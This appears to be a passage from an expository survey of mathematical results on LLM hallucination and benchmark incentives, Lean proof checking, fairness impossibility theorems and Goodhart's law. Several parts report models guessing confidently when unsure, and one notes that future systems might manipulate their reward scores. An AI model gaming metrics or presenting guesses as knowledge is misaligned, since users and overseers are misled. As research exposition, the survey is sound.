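Kalai and colleagues therefore claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through just this first stage of training. They point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to output "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would have a large δ because it would predict ordinary writing badly. Obituaries usually give a date of birth, for example, so a good predictor of them has to put probability on some dates, whereas a truthful assistant that didn't know the date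 would leave it out.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue, by contrast, that every computable model must hallucinate on some input. They number all the models and all the inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from model 1's answer to input 1, from model 2's answer to input 2, and so on. Because they construct this truth to differ from the models' answers, the argument does not show that any model must be wrong about chemistry or birthdays. They also use the halting problem: no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But this second argument applies only to models that always answer yes or no, not to those that may abstain, so the disagreement is largely about whether failing to answer counts as hallucinating.

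### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues adapt an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many errors to expect from a base model. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the people's birthdays in a corpus appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text from the same source will not have appeared in the corpus. The model can only guess at those, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

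The proof uses once-mentioned facts only to estimate how many facts the model never saw. It does not show that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong, since a model may memorise every one of them.

The full theorem subtracts several terms from the 20%. For birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, the largest is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, so the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are, so that no pattern in the other facts helps to predict them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, contrasts spelling, where errors disappear as models grow, with a pet's birthday, which cannot be predicted from patterns.

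Many errors have other causes. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real titles tend to appear many times in a corpus. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. In another of their examples, a model repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Language models take in text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count, so the error did not come from a fact missing from the corpus. A newer model that spelled the word out first got the answer right.

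### Why guessing pays

After the first stage, developers train the model further to be a useful assistant. This removes many falsehoods, including some common misconceptions it learned from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues argue that other falsehoods remain because of how benchmarks score answers.

High accuracy guarantees that most of a model's answers are true if few of the test's labels are wrong. If a model agrees with 95% of the labels and 3% of the labels are wrong, its answers are true on between 92% and 98% of the questions. But accuracy counts an abstention as an error. A model that is 30% confident of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing scores higher even at 1% confidence, so the best policy for accuracy alone is never to abstain.

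The standard remedy is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose the test should encourage an answer only when the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer given with confidence *c* then earns

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Abstaining is now much better.

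| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The American SAT once used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question state its threshold, as human exams usually do. If the threshold is hidden, a bold model scores better than a cautious one when the threshold is low and worse when it is high. If the threshold is stated, the best policy, whatever its value, is to answer whenever confidence exceeds *t*.

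Testing a model at one threshold shows only whether its confidence is above that threshold. Testing it at every threshold from 0 to 1 would show more. If an abstention at threshold *t* earns *t* points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the incentive is the same as with the penalty. A model with true confidence *c* that acts as though its confidence were *q* then averages *cq* + (1 − *q*²)/2 over all thresholds. This average is highest when *q* equals *c*, so it is itself a proper scoring rule.

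Somebody still has to choose *t* for each use, because an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm. The school district faced the same kind of choice when it had to decide how much worse it is to miss a pupil than to flag one needlessly.

### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent benchmarks scored uncertainty in mid-2025. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher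 than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues sampled only ten benchmarks, drawn from four popular leaderboards. Less prominent tests sometimes do reward abstention. A question in one such test describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. This does not measure truthfulness either. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and the largest possible when they are all right.

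A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. There Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

Although o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its low score had come from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

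Kalai and colleagues also tried a remedy for hallucination on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, however, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the remedy was different in that case.

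Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points. They would have scored higher by never answering, even though they had been told the penalty. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough if a model misestimates its chance of being right, and some researchers have tried to correct these estimates in training.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so a test that includes one differs from ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912, but check". There is a proof that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not that such grading is the main reason models still guess. Developers can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though the model's caution lowered its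 accuracy.

### When a computer accepts a proof

In formal mathematics, a right-or-wrong score comes close to guaranteeing truth. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. Those rules never lead from true statements to a false one, so if the axioms are true and the kernel has no bugs, every theorem it accepts is true. The number of papers that repeat a lemma has no effect on whether the kernel accepts it. Rejection doesn't show that a theorem is false, because a faulty proof can have a true conclusion.

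An example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to write a complete Lean version in 24 days. They found many errors in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

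The most substantial problem was in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and avoided it by taking another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. In this case, publication was a decent guide to whether the theorem was true but a poor guide to whether its proof was sound.

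Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a formal mathematics blog post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

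Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous slips make a theorem easier to prove. If someone accidentally restricts a theorem to numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, the proof is trivial because no such numbers exist.

Checking a statement can be a large job. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those 26 carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a simple group off the list, because the list would then be incomplete and Lean should have accepted no proof that it was complete. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, since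 a list with extra groups can still be complete.

The theorem checked in Lean is sometimes not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI claims to have proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that it had, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title might well assume so.

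Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original is 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, which established that the statement was true but not that the original argument was valid.

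Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the nearest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's lemma is false. The mismatch does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma still has to check its proof.

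## Mathematical results on justice: what fairness criteria guarantee

Lean can check a proof only after someone has stated the theorem precisely. "Fair" has several precise definitions, and mathematicians have proved that these usually conflict.

### Four criteria and the ideas behind them

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as high risk. Let *g* be a defendant's group, and let *D* = 1 if the tool flags the defendant and *Y* = 1 if the defendant later reoffends. The vertical bar means "among", so P(*D* = 1 ∣ *g*) is the share of group *g* that the tool flags. Some tools give a score *s* between 0 and 1 instead of a flag.

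| Criterion | What must be the same for every group | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *g*), the share flagged | Benefits and burdens should fall on groups in proportion to their size |
| Equal error rates | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, *g*) and P(*D* = 0 ∣ *Y* = 1, *g*) | People who behave alike deserve like treatment |
| Calibration | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *s*, *g*), which must equal *s* | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |
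| Equal predictive value | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, *g*) | People who are equally likely to reoffend deserve like treatment |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defendants who do not reoffend that the tool flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders that it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equal error rates, requires only that the tool find the same share of positive cases in each group.

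Each criterion has some justification. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.6 means a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, a judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. If the error rates differ, harmless people in one group are more likely to be jailed than harmless people in another. Demographic parity is a natural aim for hiring or college admissions, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it hard to justify for predictions of crime.

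### Why they conflict

The base rate *p* is the share of a group who reoffend. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of harmless people flagged, and dividing by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of harmless people in the group, gives Chouldechova's identity:

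FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For example, a tool might have a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Harmless people | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 80 |
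| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but it flags people who do not reoffend four times as often in group A as in the other group. Chouldechova used the identity to explain why the court tool COMPAS had unequal error rates.

The court can close this gap only by opening another. Suppose it requires an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. In group A, the tool must flag 300 reoffenders and only 50 people who would not reoffend, so 86% of those it flags reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. If the court instead keeps the PPV at 0.6 and lowers group A's FPR to 10%, the tool can flag only 75 of group A's reoffenders. It misses 85% of them, compared with 40% in group B.

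The identity does allow PPV, FPR and the miss rate to be equal across groups if the tool never flags anyone who would not reoffend. PPV would then be 1 and FPR 0 in both groups, and the tool could miss 40% of reoffenders in each. But 29% of the people it labelled "low risk" in group A would reoffend, compared with 9% in group B. Calibration rules this out because it applies to low scores as well as high ones.

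Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a scoring method can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration. The other two extend equal error rates to scores. People who reoffend must have the same average score in every group, and people who do not reoffend must also have the same average score in every group.

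The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of harmless people and *y* the average score of reoffenders. A group's overall average is then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*, and rearranging gives

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

In group A this means *x* = 1 − *y*, and in group B it means *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. Both equations hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and even a tool that gives everyone the score *p* meets all three conditions.

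Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can almost meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria when base rates differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the groups' average scores differ too. Equal error rates are compatible with demographic parity only if the tool flags people who reoffend and people who don't at the same rate, as a lottery would.

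### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not show which criterion is just. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems also do not show that justice is impossible. That conclusion depends on the premise that justice requires all the criteria at once, which the theorems do not prove. The conflict between criteria is not a reason to prefer human judges to algorithms, because the proof applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's intuition.

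Meeting every criterion in the theorem wouldn't guarantee justice either. A perfect predictor would meet them all, because it makes no errors in either group and its scores are calibrated. In the example, it would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that if discrimination and poverty produced such a difference, jailing people because of it punishes a community for conditions that others imposed on it. The tool's statistics can't refute that argument, though it can be disputed on other grounds.

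The base rates may also be wrong. In Cofone's example, two groups reoffended equally often, but police arrested one group's reoffenders twice as often as the other's. The fairness criteria would fully conflict for a tool that predicts re-arrest, even though the groups have equal reoffending rates. So before choosing between criteria, a court should find out how much of the difference between groups comes from its records.

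### When equal lending lowers credit scores

A fairness criterion describes decisions at the moment an institution makes them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to people afterwards. In its model, a bank lends to everyone above a cut-off credit score, which may differ between two groups. Repayment earns the bank a profit and raises the borrower's score, while default costs the bank money and lowers the score.

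In the simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A borrower with probability *q* of repaying has an expected change of 75*q* − 150(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only when *q* is above 80%. Borrowers between these two thresholds would benefit from a loan on average, but the bank turns them away. A fairness criterion that makes the bank lend to them helps their group, but one that makes it lend to people far below the lower threshold harms the group.

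In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. Their expected changes in score are +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points respectively.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −6 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to the best 20% of the first group. Suppose it also lends to the 70% of a second group who each have a 90% chance of repaying, and a regulator then imposes demographic parity. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1, the bank forgoes 0.5 for each of these good customers it turns away and loses 2 on each loan to someone in the first group with a 40% chance of repaying. If the second group is more than four times as large as the first, the bank therefore does best by lending to 70% of both, and the average score in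 the first group, which the rule was meant to protect, falls by 6 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the danger of over-lending is greatest when the protected group is small.

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 82% white and 18% Black. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. When it cost ten times as much, the bank lent less to everybody and the harm disappeared. Equal opportunity didn't lower Black borrowers' average score in either simulation, though they prove that it can cause this kind of harm in other populations.

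The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. Within the model, fairness criteria are more likely to help a group if the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay, because the bank would otherwise lend it too little. Where outcomes can be forecast reliably, Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the parity rule, capping the profit the bank must give up, and choosing the loans that raise the group's scores most. However, a group's average credit score is itself a proxy for how well its members are doing.

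*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the same model and finds that a lender can recover the cost of modest steps towards fairness. Lending to an applicant exactly at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the applicant repays, the lender gains a better customer for next time, and if the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next request. Lending to applicants slightly below that point therefore costs very little now and can bring a gain later.

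In one of their simulations, repayment added 75 points, default subtracted 150 and refusal subtracted 50. The lender gave a weight between 0 and 1 to fairness, defined as a low refusal rate for the group it refused most. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight made at least one side better off and neither worse off. Raising the weight to 0.19 lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged.

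This is consistent with the earlier result because Valdrighi and colleagues measure applicants' interests by how often the lender refuses them, so a loan that ends in default still counts as a benefit at the time. They also show that the lender's accuracy can rise because applicants are doing worse. In an extreme simulation where borrowers gained no points for repaying and lost 150 for defaulting, more lending to Black applicants reduced their later chances of repaying. The lender's accuracy improved because more of the people it then refused would have defaulted.

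### Equality by doing worse

Developers can satisfy an equality rule by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that common machine learning methods do it by default. In their main example, cancer screening, a rule requires the system to find the same share of cancers in Black and white patients, but that share could be 90% or 10%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and this choice causes the levelling down.

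Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system finds 80 of the white patients and 68 of the Black patients. There are two simple ways to close the gap:

- Level up by flagging 40 more Black patients, each with a 30% risk. This finds 12 more cancers and adds 28 false alarms, so the system makes 16 fewer correct predictions.
- Level down by no longer flagging 20 white patients, each with a 60% risk. This misses 12 more cancers and removes 8 false alarms, so the system makes 4 fewer correct predictions.

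A method that protects accuracy will level down, even though this helps no Black patient. In practice, methods tend to level one group down and the other up, because changing the predictions the model is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a well-calibrated model, changing these predictions equalises the groups with the smallest loss of accuracy.

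Giving missed cancers more weight than false alarms would catch more cancers overall, but the tendency would remain. The borderline would move to a lower risk, and changing predictions on both sides of it would again add the least weighted error.

To see whether this happens in ordinary use, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On census data, Fairlearn closed the gap on three criteria by improving the figure for one sex and worsening it for the other. A sample from IBM's toolkit did the same on German credit data. Developers can easily miss this because fairness reports tend to give only the gap between groups, which can shrink by the same amount whether one group rose or the other fell. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, because the gap is a useful warning but becomes a poor guide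 once developers select models for having a small one.

Levelling down does not always happen. If a model cannot tell the groups apart, it cannot change their borderline cases separately. But the result may be even worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer positive cases in every group.

Achieving equality by making some people worse off can be justified. When Benton County, Oregon, faced a legal challenge to its decision to let same-sex couples marry, it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the question was settled. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools to avoid integrating them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Both policies treated everyone equally, so a measure of equality can't distinguish them.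 A college with a fixed sports budget may also have to take money from men's teams to fund women's teams, but finding cancer in one patient doesn't require missing it in another.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as a rule that the system must find at least 80% of cancers in every group. Work on lending supports the idea that outcomes depend on the measure of fairness used. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in their model, a lender that gives more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas one that tries to narrow the gap between groups may accept fewer people from the better-off group. In one simulation, narrowing the gap raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. However, their model does not limit the number of loans. With a fixed number of places, helping one group means refusing members of another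 under either measure.

### Changing the decision instead

Green thinks researchers have defined the problem too narrowly. He argues that the conflict between fairness criteria is troubling when an attribute is more common in an oppressed group than in others and the decision punishes people for having it. Reformers can try to change either condition instead of choosing between criteria.

For pretrial detention, changing the attribute might mean improving access to education, welfare and housing, which Green cites as reducing crime. Changing the punishment might mean detaining fewer people whatever their risk, or responding to a high risk score with support instead of jail. He treats college admissions the same way. Better schools for Black children would narrow the gap in qualifications, and more routes to a comfortable life without a degree would make rejection less harmful.

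Only the first kind of reform escapes the theorem, because it brings base rates together. Less punishment leaves the error rates unchanged, but how much each one matters depends on what the decision does to people. If a flag in the earlier example brought help with housing instead of jail, the tool would still flag 40% of people in group A who would not reoffend and 10% in group B, but those people would have little to complain about. The people with reason to complain would be those who needed help and didn't get it, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups.

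A judge at a hearing can't change the housing supply, and some defendants may be too dangerous to release with support alone. Green notes that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without observing more reoffending. That is encouraging, but the choice between liberty and safety is hardest for serious charges. He would still use the formal criteria where group differences don't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't deepen one. For the cases in between, his argument offers more guidance to legislators than to judges.

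### Keeping metrics that disagree

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) accept that fairness metrics conflict but argue that developers should keep them as separate aims. People disagree about fairness, and each metric reflects a view that some of them hold, so dropping a metric excludes that view from the evaluation. Dai and Xiao also compare fairness to intelligence, which no single test captures, and conclude that several partial measures preserve more of the concept than one. Finally, they argue that a model trained towards conflicting aims is less likely to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

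The second reason is a good one for measuring every metric. A court that saw only the equal PPVs in the earlier example would not learn of the false positive rates of 40% and 10%. But displaying every metric doesn't settle which tool to use, and a metric's existence is poor evidence that anybody affected by the tool shares the idea of fairness behind it. Dai and Xiao recommend setting tolerances for how far a system may miss each metric. Somebody has to choose those tolerances, and choosing wide ones for error rates and a narrow one for calibration would bring back most of the original dispute.

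Their evidence for the benefit to training comes largely from problems other than fairness. For example, a method for handling conflicting aims improved a vision model that learned to label objects and estimate depth at the same time. This makes it plausible that several fairness metrics would also limit one another, but confirming it would require a fairness experiment.

### How much the conflict costs

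The impossibility theorems rule out satisfying the criteria exactly at the same time, but satisfying them approximately may be enough. Dai and Xiao report a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues, which found many models that satisfied several incompatible criteria to within small disparities. The identity explains how this can happen. If the base rates in the earlier example were 25% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%, the same PPV and FNR would give false positive rates of 13.3% and 10%, a gap that many people could accept.

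The loss of accuracy depends on the criterion. Dai and Xiao cite work by Hardt and colleagues in which equalising error rates reduced accuracy very little, and a study by Rodolfa and colleagues of several public-policy problems in which equalising the share of positive cases found barely reduced precision. Demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of each group, makes some error unavoidable when base rates differ. If a tool flags a share *r* of a group in which a share *p* will reoffend, it must be wrong about at least |*p* − *r*| of the group. Zhao and Gordon proved that when *r* is the same in both groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For base rates of 50% and 20%, the sum is at least 30 percentage points, however good the data.

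People can be harmed even when accuracy falls only slightly. In the cancer example, levelling down reduced the number of correct predictions by only 4, a quarter of the reduction from levelling up, but it left 12 more cancers undetected.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared lending policies on German credit data using two pairs of measures, accuracy with equal opportunity and the lender's expected profit with the benefit to applicants. Policies that made the best trade-offs on the first pair were often poor on the second. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit when the aim was to do as well as possible for the worse-off group, but kept less than 75% when the aim was to eliminate the gap between groups.

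## Mathematical results on Goodhart's law: when optimising a proxy does harm

The fairness criteria conflict even when none of them is optimised very far. Other theorems describe what happens to a goal as a system optimises a single proxy more and more strongly. Depending on the assumptions, performance on the goal keeps improving, stops improving or collapses.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

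Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If developers train 100 equally good chatbots and test each on 200 questions, one will come top by luck and will probably do worse on new questions. No inexact metric can avoid this, but it is the mildest of the four types. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayesian statistics can correct for it. If quality and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, a chatbot that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, and is still a better choice than one that scores 8 above.

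Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which people checked the metric. Suppose the extra crop from *w* units of fertiliser is *w* − *w*²/100, and a model's training data covers only farms that use 5 units or fewer. A straight line fits this data well, because the squared term is at most 0.25. For 100 units of fertiliser, the line predicts an extra crop of nearly 100, but the true figure is zero.

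Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as job applicants who fill their résumés with words that a screening model scores highly. The second party can also be the system being trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its own models as too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, but says that later models might.

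### Why omitted goods disappear

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) shows how much harm optimising a proxy can do when resources are limited. The paper models the state of the world as a list of features that people value. More of any feature is better, but each uses up resources and has a minimum value. A person cares about all the features but gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of them.

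Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four features, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows what could happen if no feature can fall below 0 and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

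| | Start | Best state | Proxy at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy | 4 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

A machine that reaches the best state will carry on past it, because the proxy can still rise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If diversity, an omitted feature, were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

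The proof applies only if every feature competes for the same resources. If diverse content attracted advertisers, cutting it might reduce revenue, and the proof would not apply.

Minimising the omitted features isn't always bad either. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, which cannot add up to more than 5. If true value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy counts only *y*, maximising the proxy sets *y* to 5 and *x* to 0. This also maximises true value, because a unit of *y* is worth twice as much as a unit of *x* and counts the same towards the limit.

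### Neth's two conditions

Neth looks for conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm. In his main example, *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True value is *x* + *y*. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Since beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is *x* alone. Maximising it pushes *y* down to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and true value are both about 4.25.

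If the world starts at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), true value rises from 4 to 4.25, but it could have reached 6. A machine could raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, since 2⁴ + 2² = 20. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness would then require destroying all the beauty, which would lower true value from 6 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm, Compactness, requires that for any level of value, the feasible states with at least that value form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below that level. They prove that, under Compactness, maximising an incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, as long as some omitted feature can fall far enough.

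Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because omitted features may not be able to fall far enough to make the world worse. His example satisfies Compactness, but a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −1, true value would end at about 3.3, below where it started.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it requires that true value have no lower limit. Suppose true value is 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This formula ranks every state exactly as *x* + *y* does, so moving from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still lowers true value. But the states with a value of at least 0 now include all the feasible ones. The compactness condition does not take into account the features' lowest values, so this set is unbounded and the condition fails.

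Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest value now, and every achievable state that puts it at its lowest value is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than doing nothing would.

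| Start | True value | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Falls from 6 to 4.25 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| (2, 2) | Rises from 4 to 4.25 | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Only Actual Balance distinguishes the two starting points. It also requires less precision about value than Compactness does, because people need to know only which states are worse than the present, not by how much. For Minimal Balance, they need to know only which states are best.

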